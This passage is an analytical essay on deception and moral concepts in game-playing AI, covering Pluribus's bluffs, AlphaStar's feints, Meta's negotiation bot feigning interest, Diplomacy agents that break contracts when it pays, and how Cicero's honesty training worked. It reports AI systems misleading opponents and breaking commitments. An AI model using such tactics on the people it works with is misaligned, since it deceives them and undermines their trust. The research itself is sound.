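Narrower definitions require an intention to mislead. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed one for AI systems in 2023, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies it to small games. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. The definition explains belief and intention through behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if it would have done at least as well with a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

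The first example resembles a bluff. A defender is strong 90 percent of the time and weak 10 percent of the time, and an attacker wants to attack only the weak. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 more for standing its ground if strong or retreating if weak. Its best policy is to always stand its ground, and the attacker's best reply is to attack only those who retreat. A weak defender that stands its ground gives up 1 point to gain 2. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the weak defender would retreat and collect all 3. The weak defender therefore stands its ground in order to prevent the attack, and the attacker stays away because it falsely believes the defender is strong, so this is also deception under the intentional definition.

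Pluribus's successful bluffs arguably meet the same conditions. An opponent who folds acts as though Pluribus had the better hand, and would have called if they had seen its cards. Pluribus acts on the cards it actually holds. If it were certain to win the pot whether or not it bet, it would have no reason to bet a losing hand. When an opponent calls, the bluff has failed and nobody has a false belief to act on.

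Sahbane and colleagues quote a philosophical definition in which a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief, but their formal version requires only that the deceiver intend the other party's decision. A poker program is trained to make opponents fold at the right times. It does this by causing false beliefs, but no part of the training targets those beliefs. Pluribus comes closest to representing other players' beliefs when it tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each possible hand, since a well-informed opponent would draw the same inferences from its bets. It uses this record to stay unpredictable, not to make an opponent believe something in particular. The case that Pluribus deceives is therefore weak if deception requires the aim of causing a particular belief.

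Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes a test that falls between the behavioural and the psychological definitions. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it will trade and then deny it, but not because misleading people brings any advantage. Evidence of a deceptive mechanism must show that the system favours misleading behaviour more when it is advantageous. He treats poker bluffs as a baseline example, since misrepresenting a hand can raise expected winnings. The updates in the $100 game show this dependence directly, because the bluff disappears when the opponent always calls and returns when the opponent always folds. Shkolnikov adds that even a deceptive mechanism would not establish that the system was the author of the deception.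 Pluribus's designers gave it the goal of winning chips, but it developed the tactic of bluffing through self-play.

### AlphaStar's feints

StarCraft II hides much of the map, so players have to scout to see what their opponents are doing. This lets a player feint by sending troops towards one place to draw the defenders there, then attacking somewhere else. Like a bluff, a feint works only if similar moves are often real, since opponents would otherwise learn to ignore it.

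DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players from recordings of their games. It then improved the program by reinforcement learning in a league, where AlphaStar played current and past versions of itself, as well as other agents trained to find weaknesses. The final version ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players. Brown and Sandholm point out that people learned to beat the StarCraft programs with experience, possibly because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium.

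The evidence that AlphaStar feinted is thin. Park and colleagues write that it learned to send forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there, and cite a 2019 news article by Kelsey Piper. They also say this ability helped AlphaStar reach its ranking, but they don't say how often it feinted or compare its results with and without feints.

If the feints were systematic, they easily fit the behavioural definition, since the opponent moves defenders to meet an attack that isn't coming. To apply the intentional definition, researchers would need to know whether AlphaStar would have sent the troops if the defenders had been certain to move anyway. They could in principle test this by changing what the opponent sees and seeing whether AlphaStar changes its plan, but Park and colleagues report no such test.

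It is also unclear where the feints came from. Human players feint, so AlphaStar may have learned to do it from their replays, and league training may only have kept the tactic because it won games. In that case, AlphaStar would show that training to win preserves a human tactic, which is a weaker result than if training had produced the tactic itself. Pluribus is the better example of a system that learned to mislead without imitating humans.

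### Feigned interest in a negotiation

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, trained a program to bargain in English. Two players had to divide a small collection of books, hats and balls. Each item had a different value for each player, and neither could see the other's values. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each player, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The game isn't zero-sum, because a player who likes hats and a player who likes books can both do well.

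The program first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people recruited online. The resulting model wrote fluently but gave in too easily. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the program negotiated with a copy of the imitation model and learned from its own scores. They kept the copy fixed because the conversations drifted away from human language when both sides learned. The program also planned each reply by generating ten possible messages, simulating the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sending the message with the best average score.

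In one published conversation, the program uses the tactic that Lewis and colleagues call deceptive. To the program, the two hats were worth 5 points each, and the four books and one ball were worth nothing. It began by asking for all the hats and books, offering only the ball in return. When the human refused, it asked for just the hats. The human agreed and got 6 points, while the program got all 10. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases of this kind and conclude that the program had learned to deceive without being designed to.

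This description is fair under the behavioural definition if the pattern was as regular as they suggest. The opening offer makes the books seem important, so the later concession looks generous. But the program never said that it wanted the books. It only made an offer, and its later statement that it needed the hats was true, so this conversation contains no lie in Sobel's sense.

It is less certain that the program intended to deceive. Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a complex skill that requires hypothesising about another person's beliefs and that children learn relatively late. Their program predicted what the other side would say and averaged the resulting scores, which doesn't obviously involve any hypothesis about beliefs. It may also have asked for the books only because people often open by asking for a lot. The researchers say that people in their data were generally honest,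 but they don't report the comparisons that Shkolnikov's test calls for, namely how often the imitation model feigned interest and whether the trained program did so more when doing so raised its score.

Aggressive bargaining worked much better against the simulated partner than against people. The full system, with both reinforcement learning and planning, averaged 8.3 points to 4.2 against the imitation model. Against people it averaged 4.6 to 4.2 and reached agreement in only 57 percent of conversations, compared with 77 percent for the imitation model. Because failed negotiations were worth nothing, its average was slightly below the 4.7 that the imitation model scored against people. Many people chose to walk away with no points rather than give in to a partner who wouldn't compromise. The system also often expressed agreement and then made a counter-offer in the same message, which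 people found frustrating. These failures give some support to Ernest Davis's argument that a machine needs a working knowledge of people's morals to manipulate them well, since a partner's sense of fair treatment affected the score and the simulated partner captured it poorly.

### Bluffing within agreed rules

One can object that misleading play in a game is not a moral matter, because poker players know that others will bluff and accept this when they sit down. *The Moral Poker Face* treats bluffing as a type of deception that is permissible in poker and sometimes even required. The paper disputes László Mérő's argument that bluffing is also permissible in everyday life, partly on the grounds that people in everyday situations do not know that bluffing is part of the game.

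If this is right, a poker program's bluffs reveal very little about how lacking moral concepts affects its behavior, because a scrupulous person with the same cards might make the same bets. The more relevant wrong in poker is collusion, where two players secretly work together against a third. Brown and Sandholm asked the human players not to collude intentionally. The copies of Pluribus couldn't collude, since they did not know who their opponents were and never adapted to them, so their compliance is no sign that they understood the rule.

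The reply to this objection is that bluffing takes the same skill wherever it is used. Given a set of actions and payoffs, regret minimisation will find profitable bluffs whether or not the other side has agreed to a game that allows them. Brown and Sandholm present Libratus's techniques as largely independent of poker, and mention negotiation, finance, cybersecurity and military uses. A person who bluffs at cards but not when selling a used car has some idea of where bluffing is allowed, but the algorithm has no such limit unless someone builds one into the payoffs or the available actions.

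This reply is right about the training method but overstated if it refers to the trained program. Pluribus's policy covers only betting in hold'em, so it can't negotiate the sale of a car. To use the method elsewhere, people would have to describe a new situation as a game and decide what counts as winning, and they would be responsible for those choices. The worry is greater for a system that can apply a tactic to new situations by itself.

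It is less clear what rules participants in the bargaining experiment had agreed to. The researchers told them to try hard to get as many points as they could, and most people expect some posturing when they haggle. But the researchers also told them that they were negotiating with other people, and few seem to have realised that their partner was a machine. Participants may have agreed to face a tough human bargainer, but not a program that had practised its tactics in thousands of simulated negotiations.

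Developers can also add a restriction that isn't part of the reward. In the defender game, the honest policy of retreating when weak averages 2.8 points and the deceptive one 2.9, so ordinary training finds the deceptive policy. Sahbane and colleagues trained honest defenders in two ways. In the first, the defender learned as though its choice could not affect the attacker, which removed any reason to bluff. This method failed in a second game, where one player had to give another useful information, because it also removed any reason to communicate. The second method, shielding, rejected any improved policy that was deceptive, and it found the best honest policy in both games. But the researchers had to specify in advance which claim the program must not deceive anyone about, and the shield had to check every possible situation, which is easy when a defender is either weak or strong but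 quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

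## What it takes to have a moral concept

Few people would say a Go or poker program has a moral concept, but it is harder to say exactly what the program lacks. Its behaviour may not show what is missing, since a scrupulous person holding the same cards as the poker program Pluribus might make the same bets. Some Diplomacy programs even punish players who break agreements, which looks like moral behaviour. A test for moral concepts therefore has to consider what a system represents and how it uses the representation, as well as what it does.

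### Three conditions

To have a moral concept, a system needs an internal state that tracks the moral property across varied cases. A state that tracks betrayal has to be active when a friend repeats a secret, a general changes sides or a Diplomacy player attacks an ally, although these acts look nothing alike. It also has to stay inactive in near misses, such as when a friend repeats a secret with permission. A filter that searches messages for the word "traitor" does neither, because it misses betrayals described in other words and flags messages that use the word when nobody was betrayed.

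The system must also use this state in some cases where no reward depends on it. A dog that leaves the roast alone only while its owner is in the room is responding to the owner's presence. An act can be a betrayal whether or not it is rewarded, so a state that only predicts reward or punishment doesn't represent betrayal, even if it coincides with betrayal throughout training. A system that learned a concept from rewards can still meet this condition. A child may learn from scolding that hitting is wrong, but she can then say that a character in a story did wrong, even though she has nothing to gain or lose by her answer.

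Finally, the state must affect the system's judgments or choices. Footage from a shop's security camera contains the information that distinguishes a theft from a purchase, but the camera does not use that information. Similarly, a researcher who can read a property off a network's internal states has not yet shown that the network uses it.

### Knowing what is wrong and not caring

A system can have a moral concept without caring about it, because using the concept in judgments is enough. Philosophers discuss this possibility using the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes as a rational, strong-willed person who apparently makes moral judgments but is completely indifferent to them.

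Philosophers disagree about whether there could be an amoralist, someone who sincerely makes moral judgments but isn't motivated by them. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation to avoid it, although depression, weakness of will or a stronger desire may keep them from acting on it. On this view, apparent amoralists either don't grasp the concept of wrongness or don't mean what they say. R. M. Hare suggested that they use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. For example, a criminal hoping for a shorter sentence may tell the judge that he knows his act was "wrong" and mean only that other people call it wrong.

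Externalists reply that moral judgments usually motivate people because of other features of human psychology, such as sympathy, which could be missing. They point to cases like a woman who has helped the sick and poor for 20 years and decides she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to help, but the judgment no longer moves her. Bromwich (2013) notes that internalism has roots in common-sense morality but seems to conflict with everyday examples of amoralism.

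The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks there are real amoralists. Some patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, at the front of the brain, reason about moral questions at a normal level and reach the usual answers, but often don't act on them. They also lack the change in skin conductance that emotionally charged material normally produces, which Roskies takes as a sign that they are not motivated. Her critics reply that these patients do feel some motivation, that they lack moral concepts after all, or that they judge only in Hare's sense. The evidence doesn't settle the dispute, since the two sides disagree about what counts as a moral judgment.

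Whether internalists are right matters less for machines than it may seem. If they are, an indifferent machine could have the concept of wrongness only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, as the concept of what people call wrong. But even to predict what people would call wrong in cases they have never discussed, the machine would need an internal state that tracks wrongness across a wide range of cases, and it could make such predictions when it had nothing at stake. Such a state would also be enough for Bostrom's motivational scaffolding.

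Caring about a norm also comes in degrees. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who comply with a norm for its own sake from those who comply for another purpose, and proposes to measure the difference by how much their compliance depends on outside rewards. This measures motivation rather than understanding. A merchant who keeps promises only to protect his reputation scores low on it, even though he knows what a promise is.

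### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so any human concept in its network must have come from the game itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts. They defined a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. One such function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated functions, such as those for king safety and mobility, came from the formulas that the chess program Stockfish 8 uses to judge positions.

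The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and ran them through the network. They recorded its activations, the numbers that each of its 20 main layers passes on to the next. There are 16,384 of these per layer. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to predict the concept's value from one layer's activations:

predicted value = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, and b is a constant. Training penalised large weights, so most ended up at zero. A probe this simple can't compute king safety from scratch, so it succeeds only if the network has already done most of the computation. For concepts with continuous values, the researchers fitted each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They also trained probes on the raw description of the board, to see what the network had added, and on random numbers, to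 check that a probe wouldn't succeed on just any data.

The score for these concepts is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average every time. A score of 0.75 means the probe's mean squared error is a quarter of what guessing the average would give. Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored very low early in training, but by step 64,000 of a million they scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead even without its tree search. Some probes failed throughout, especially those for pawn concepts.

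McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict the network's value output from six of Stockfish's concepts. Material, the balance of pieces on the board, began to matter after about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed at about 32,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

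The probes are good evidence that AlphaZero tracks these properties across varied positions, particularly because the positions came from human games it had never seen. The evidence that it uses them is less direct. A probe may have found something that only correlates with king safety, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not show causation. They could have altered the relevant activations to see what changed, but this might have put the network into a state that never occurs in play and made its output meaningless. Still, Kramnik's observations fit the measurements well, and it would be surprising if the network computed these concepts and then ignored them.

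*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later described how researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that human players did not already have. The researchers checked that another program could learn these concepts, and used puzzles to teach them to four top grandmasters. Self-play can therefore produce new concepts that people can learn, as well as ones they already recognise.

### Why AlphaZero could not have found moral concepts

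AlphaZero's input consists of the current positions of the pieces, their positions over the previous seven half-moves, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain possible, and counts of moves and repetitions. If two games have exactly the same moves, but in one of them Black has taken a bribe to lose, the network receives the same input in both. A network can only transform the information in its input, so its activations are also the same, and no probe could distinguish the honest game from the corrupt one.

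If AlphaZero's input included a signal that a player had been bribed, the network would soon learn that bribed players lose, and a probe would find the signal among its activations. But the network would use the signal only to predict the result, as it uses a missing rook. That is enough for a concept of king safety, because a king's safety matters in chess only through its effect on who wins. The wrongness of taking a bribe doesn't depend on who wins, and nothing in AlphaZero's training would reward the network for representing it.

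A Go program receives only the positions of stones, and a poker program receives only cards and bets, so neither has moral facts to learn from. Their lack of moral concepts is no more surprising than their lack of a concept of weather, and it can't show that skill at beating opponents gets in the way of moral learning. A fairer test needs a game in which players can make and break promises.

### Agreements and sanctions in Diplomacy

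In the board game Diplomacy, players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, each trying to own a majority of the provinces called supply centres. All moves take effect at once, and a unit can support another player's attack, so players gain by coordinating, but their agreements are not binding. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when programs can make agreements and break them.

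The researchers began with agents that had learned Diplomacy without communication, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They froze the agents' policy and value networks and added hand-written procedures for negotiating. A contract between two players restricted each of them to a set of allowed moves for the coming turn. In one version, the only possible contract was peace, which stopped the two players from attacking each other. In the other, a contract fixed every move both players would make that turn.

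An agent decides whether it wants a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. To choose among the more detailed contracts, it looks for the one with the highest value of

(d₁ − d₁⁰) × (d₂ − d₂⁰)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two players' estimated chances of winning under the contract, and d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ are their chances without it. Suppose each player has a 10 percent chance without a deal. A contract that raises the chances to 16 and 12 percent scores 6 × 2 = 12, while one that raises both to 14 percent scores 4 × 4 = 16. The agent prefers the second contract, which its partner is also more likely to accept.

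When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't. With peace contracts alone, they won up to 56 percent more often. Kramár and colleagues then made contracts non-binding and compared several kinds of agent.

| Agent | What it does after making a contract | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Always keeps it | Loses to agents that break contracts |
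| Simple Deviator | Chooses its moves as if there were no contract | Clearly beats Baseline Negotiators |
| Conditional Deviator | Assumes its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it whenever that improves its own estimated chances | Wins two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps it, but makes no more contracts with a player who breaks one | Greatly reduces the Conditional Deviator's advantage, and sometimes beats it |
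| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps it, but works against a player who breaks one for the rest of the game | Beats Conditional Deviators when most players are Sanctioning Agents |

A Sanctioning Agent normally picks the move that gives it the best chance of winning. After a partner breaks a contract, the agent picks the move that maximises its own chance minus the partner's. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20 percent chance and the partner 30 percent, while another gives them 17 and 15 percent. The differences are −10 and +2, so the agent chooses the second move, giving up 3 percentage points of its own chance to reduce the partner's by 15.

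The researchers also built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the partners' ability to retaliate is small enough. It learned only these two thresholds. The researchers tried many combinations against six Sanctioning Agents and kept the one that won most often. The best version won only 1.7 percent more often than the Sanctioning Agents with peace contracts, and 1.0 percent more often with detailed ones. It kept at least 99.7 percent of its contracts. It usually broke the others late in the game, on average around turn 82 of 101 with peace contracts, and then won about half the time.

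Sanctions removed nearly all the gain from breaking agreements, but they did not make honesty completely stable. Punishing leaves the punisher worse off, so an agent could do slightly better by leaving it to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium, and they suggest that repeated games or reputations might be needed to keep learning agents cooperative.

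### Taboos that agents learn to enforce

Kramár and colleagues programmed their agents to punish, but the agents in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) had to learn to do so. They began with random networks and no representation of a norm or a punishment. Eight at a time moved around a two-dimensional world and ate berries worth 4 points each. One colour of berry was poisonous, and a hundred steps after an agent ate one, the berries it ate were worth only 1 point.

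Each agent could fire a beam. The agent lost 20 points for firing it, and a target that was hit lost 35. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that broke the taboo looked a different colour to the others, and whoever then hit it with the beam gained a net 15 points. In other populations, a harmless berry was also taboo. The researchers call this second taboo a silly rule.

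Without any taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effects came too long after they ate it. With a taboo, they first stopped firing at innocent agents, then got better at hitting offenders, and only then learned to leave the taboo berries alone. In the middle of training, groups that also had the silly taboo earned more in total than groups with only the useful one, because the extra offences gave agents more practice at punishing.

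Köster and colleagues also tested agents one at a time, with learning switched off, in a room containing only a single object. Agents from groups with the silly rule tended to avoid the harmless taboo berry even there, where nobody could punish them. This resembles a person keeping a food taboo in private, and at first sight it meets the requirement that a system use its concept where no reward depends on it.

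A simpler explanation is habit. Earlier punishments had shaped the agent's network, and switching off learning preserved their effect. Distinguishing a concept from a habit would require a case in which past rewards gave the agent no reason to respond as it did. The agents' punishing doesn't require a concept of a norm either. The simulation coloured every offender for them, so an agent only had to learn that firing at that colour earned a reward. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, states that its model does not assume that agents can understand what a rule is.

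A harder test would remove the colour and see whether the agents could recognise offences from behaviour, including new kinds of offence. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines a similar ability in people, testing whether those who watch others punish certain offences can extract abstract rules that also cover new offences.

### Whether punishing promise-breakers takes a concept of promising

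The Sanctioning Agents are a harder case than the berry-eaters because no visible mark identifies promise-breakers for them. An army's move from Piedmont to Marseilles may fulfill one contract and breach another. To respond correctly, the agent has to compare what its partner does with what the partner agreed to do, and a fixed list of forbidden moves could not replace this comparison.

The response also has the right sort of consequences, since after a breach the agent treats the offender differently for the rest of the game and will lower its own chance of winning to punish the offender. One might say that understanding promises is just being able to take part in the practice of making commitments, relying on other people's and holding them to their word. If so, it shouldn't matter that programmers wrote the procedure, any more than it matters whether a person learned about promises from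 a parent or a book.

According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, much human enforcement of norms is probably very simple. People tend to like familiar behaviour and feel uncomfortable when something unexpected happens, so they are friendlier to those who follow norms than to those who break them. If a Sanctioning Agent lacks a concept of promising because its mechanism is simple, the same may be true of some human punishers. *AI Moral Enhancement* makes a more optimistic argument that if the thinking about coalitions that Diplomacy rewards is a model of moral thinking, an AI could eventually learn moral thinking too.

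The case against the Sanctioning Agent having a moral concept is that it detects only whether its partner's move was one the contract allowed. It would punish a partner whose forbidden move did no harm, or even helped. It cannot release a partner from a promise or accept an excuse. It also misses betrayals that break no contract. Each contract covers a single turn, so if an ally who had kept the peace for twenty turns declined to renew it and attacked at once, the agent would not retaliate by changing its goal, though a human player might well feel betrayed.

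A Sanctioning Agent reacts only to breaches of contracts with itself. If France breaks its word to Germany, a Sanctioning Agent playing Turkey does not change how it treats France. It tracks something closer to "this player broke a deal with me" than to "this player broke a promise". The berry-eating agents do punish offences that have no particular victim, but they earn points for doing so.

The agent does not represent an obligation either. When it keeps a contract, its program has removed the other moves from consideration. The Conditional Deviator uses the same contracts to predict what its partner will do, and it decides by comparing two estimated chances of winning. It never judges that breaking a promise is wrong, so it differs from an amoralist, who knows that it is wrong and does it anyway.

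One could also require language. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's proposal to count compliance, enforcement and commentary as normative behaviours. If socially learned compliance were enough, female fruit flies might qualify, because they copy other females' mate preferences. If enforcement were also enough, there would be a good case for including Sanctioning Agents. Requiring commentary would exclude them, and would fit the argument that shared values need language. But producing moral words is weak evidence of having a moral concept, because Cicero's language model can produce such words whether or not anything in the system tracks what they refer to.

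The better requirement is that a system can judge dealings in which it has no stake. Language makes such judgments easy to express, but a system might show them in other ways. Sanctioning Agents have a narrow working concept of a broken contract, which is one part of the concept of promising and more than AlphaZero could ever have acquired. But they don't meet the requirement, because they don't apply this concept to dealings between other players. The concept also doesn't cover the releases, excuses and betrayals that make promising a moral matter.

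Training an agent on a wider range of promises might fix the narrowness, but it would be harder to show that the agent judges breaches in which it has no stake. If it learned to distrust France after watching France deceive Germany, the training to win would explain this, because the agent might have to deal with France later. A better test would be a breach between two players who could no longer affect the agent's result, since an agent trained only to win gains nothing by noticing it.

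## How Cicero was built and what its honesty training did

Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy agents chose their agreements from a fixed list of contracts, so a program could check exactly what each player had agreed to. People negotiate in ordinary language, where a promise can be vague or implied. Meta's Cicero was the first program to play the full game, with ordinary-language negotiation, at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues write in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that they controlled its dialogue to be largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. Critics have since pointed to messages that look like lies, which are hard to judge without knowing what the controls did.

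### The rules of Diplomacy

Seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of 75 regions. Supply centres are in 34 of these regions, and a player who owns 18 centres wins outright. The number of centres a player owns also determines how many armies and fleets they can keep.

In each spring and autumn turn, the players talk and then give each of their units one order. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across the sea. If one army attacks another and neither has support, nothing moves. If a neighbour supports the attack, it succeeds two against one. The neighbours who could give a player this support are usually also the best placed to attack that player.

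Because private conversations are one-to-one, Germany can promise its support to both France and England without either finding out. Agreements are not binding and all moves take effect at once, so a player discovers a broken promise only after the attack has happened.

The games Cicero played stopped at the end of the eighth year if nobody had won. Each player then received a share of the points proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. If five players survive with 12, 8, 6, 4 and 4 centres, the squares add up to 276, so the leader gets 144/276, or 52 percent, and the player with 8 centres gets 23 percent. The seven players' shares always add up to 100 percent, so the average score is about 14.3 percent. Cicero's planner measures the value of a move on this scale.

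### A language model that writes about plans

Cicero's messages come from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which first learned from internet text by restoring corrupted passages. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out that the model was small even at the time, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Meta then trained the model on almost 13 million messages between human players in 40,408 online games. For each message, the model received the board, recent orders, the sender's conversations and the sender's skill rating, and learned to predict what the sender wrote. During play, Meta set the rating to the top fifth of players so that the model would imitate them.

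A model trained only in this way would sound like a Diplomacy player, but its messages would have no reliable connection to its moves. Meta connected the two using intents. An intent is the set of moves that Cicero's planner has planned for Cicero and the player it is writing to. The language model takes this intent as an input when it writes a message, so the planner determines what the message proposes. In one example, Cicero plays England and asks France for support when the intent is to land an army in Belgium with French help. When the intent is to help France take Belgium, Cicero offers support.

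Cicero also has to choose the other player's half of the intent. It considers moves that the player is reasonably likely to make and that people might plausibly discuss at that point, and picks the one that would be best for Cicero.

### The planner and piKL

The planner starts from an imitation model, which uses the board and the conversation to predict the orders that people would give. On its own, this model's predictions are easily swayed by false messages. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes a position in which the model gave England a 94 percent chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model now gave Belgium an 85 percent chance. In human games, players usually write such messages after a real agreement, and the model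 had learned this correlation without learning which caused which.

Meta's remedy is an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as people normally would. It gives player i the following objective:

Uᵢ = uᵢ(π) − λ × D(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

Here uᵢ(π) is the player's expected value when everyone follows the policies π. The anchor policy, τᵢ, is the imitation model's prediction for that player. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The constant λ sets how much weight human-like play receives. For fixed predictions about the other players, the best compromise gives each move a probability proportional to

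τᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected value of move a.

Suppose people in a certain position retreat 90 percent of the time and attack 10 percent, but attacking is worth 0.25 and retreating only 0.20. piKL predicts about a 15 percent chance of an attack if λ is 0.1, but about 94 percent if λ is 0.01, because the player's interests then outweigh the usual human habit.

Each player's best policy depends on what the others will do, so Cicero repeats the calculation 256 times and averages the results. It does this separately for each pairing of itself with another player, since the other five can't see the pair's conversation. It also draws λ from a range of values, because there is no way to know how closely a particular person will follow what the conversation suggests.

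During play, Cicero predicts whether other players will keep their promises without using a lie detector. A promise changes its predictions if people who write such messages usually do what they say, but the planner gives the promise less weight if keeping it would hurt the player who made it. In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays France and proposes that England stop fighting. If England agrees and asks France to pull back its fleet, Cicero predicts an English retreat with 85 percent probability and withdraws the fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its defences. If England agrees but also asks France to abandon two exposed regions, Cicero withdraws the fleet and leaves its armies where they are.

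The values in these calculations come from another network. Meta trained it by self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour, because a program trained by self-play alone had been a poor ally for people. The network's inputs include the board and recent orders but none of the messages.

### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 a game. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but Meta waited until the experiment was over to tell Cicero's 82 opponents that they had played against a program. None of the opponents' messages during the games suggested that they had noticed.

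Cicero's mean score was 25.8 percent, against 12.4 percent for its opponents. The scores in a game add up to 100 percent, so the opponents' figure is the remaining 74.2 percent divided by six. Cicero's score was about 1.8 times the 14.3 percent that an average player gets. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. In the full table it ranked tenth of 83, but six of the nine players above it had played only once.

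To measure how much the talking contributed, Bakhtin and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given before any conversation that turn. The number of supported moves it successfully coordinated with other players rose from about 2.1 to 2.6 a game, compared with 3.5 for its human opponents. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero's play, likewise found that it relied more on strong strategy than on building alliances.

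### Removing likely lies from the training data

To train the language model on intents, Meta needed an intent for each human message. It could have used the moves that players went on to make, but some players were lying. If France promises to leave Burgundy empty and then occupies it, this method would pair the plan to occupy Burgundy with a message denying it. A language model trained on many such pairs would learn to write denials when the plan was to attack.

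Meta therefore trained a labelling model to infer the moves that a conversation pointed to. It wanted this model to learn from honest conversations, but nobody had marked the lies in the data. To find them, it looked for conversations that would probably lead to an accusation. For each turn it calculated

lie score = max over i, j of Σ P(i sends m to j at the start of the next turn)

where i and j are two players and the sum covers a list of messages m such as "you lied to me last turn". A language model estimated these probabilities from the conversation and the position that followed. Meta dropped the 5 percent of turns with the highest scores and called the rest the "truthful" subset.

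The score's name overstates what it measures. The score would tend to miss lies that had no visible effect on the board, and it could be high after an honest misunderstanding. It also doesn't measure how many lies remained in the other 95 percent.

Meta tested the labelling model on 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand. The simplest version found the right moves for 77 percent of them. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87 percent. The researchers then added messages to the end of each conversation, with both players confirming their orders, so that the model would treat the matter as settled, and accuracy rose to 93 percent. Removing the likely lies raised it to 97 percent, or about eight more messages.

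The labelling model then assigned intents to the human messages, including the lies. Ideally, France's false promise would be labelled "leave Burgundy empty", which matches its words, so the language model could learn from it as if France had been honest. This fits Andrew Goff's account in the Vice article *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, said the language model had to overcome the density of lying in its data.

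But the measure affects only how Cicero's words relate to its plans. Cicero didn't use the labelling model during play. The planner's imitation model predicts what people do after they talk, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't report removing likely lies from its training data. Removing them would probably have made its predictions worse. The planner therefore learned from games in which players broke their word, and the "truthful" subset didn't train it to choose differently.

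### Writing from the current plan

During play, the planner supplied the intents. Cicero's part of each intent was always the move it planned, at the time of writing, to make that turn. The planner produced only one such move, to avoid inconsistency between what Cicero wrote and what it did. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, this choice maximises Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate.

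Two expert players rated messages that the model generated in 126 situations, before any filtering. They judged 92.9 percent of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83.3 percent for a version without intents and 76.2 percent for one without intents or information about the board. The raters belonged to the research team but didn't know which version wrote each message. They also picked the situations for being interesting, so errors may have been less common in routine exchanges.

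Hostile plans caused some of the trouble. People rarely announce an attack beforehand, so the language model's training data contained few honest messages paired with plans to attack.

Cicero's final move could differ from a message that had matched its plan, because Cicero recalculated the plan every time it sent or received a message and played the latest version at the end of the turn. Suppose Cicero plays Italy and tells Austria that it will stay out of Trieste, as it then plans to do. Turkey offers to support an attack on Trieste, the planner calculates that the attack is now worth more, and Italy attacks. The message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, but it still became a broken commitment, which is a stated plan or promise that the speaker's final moves do not carry out, whatever the reason.

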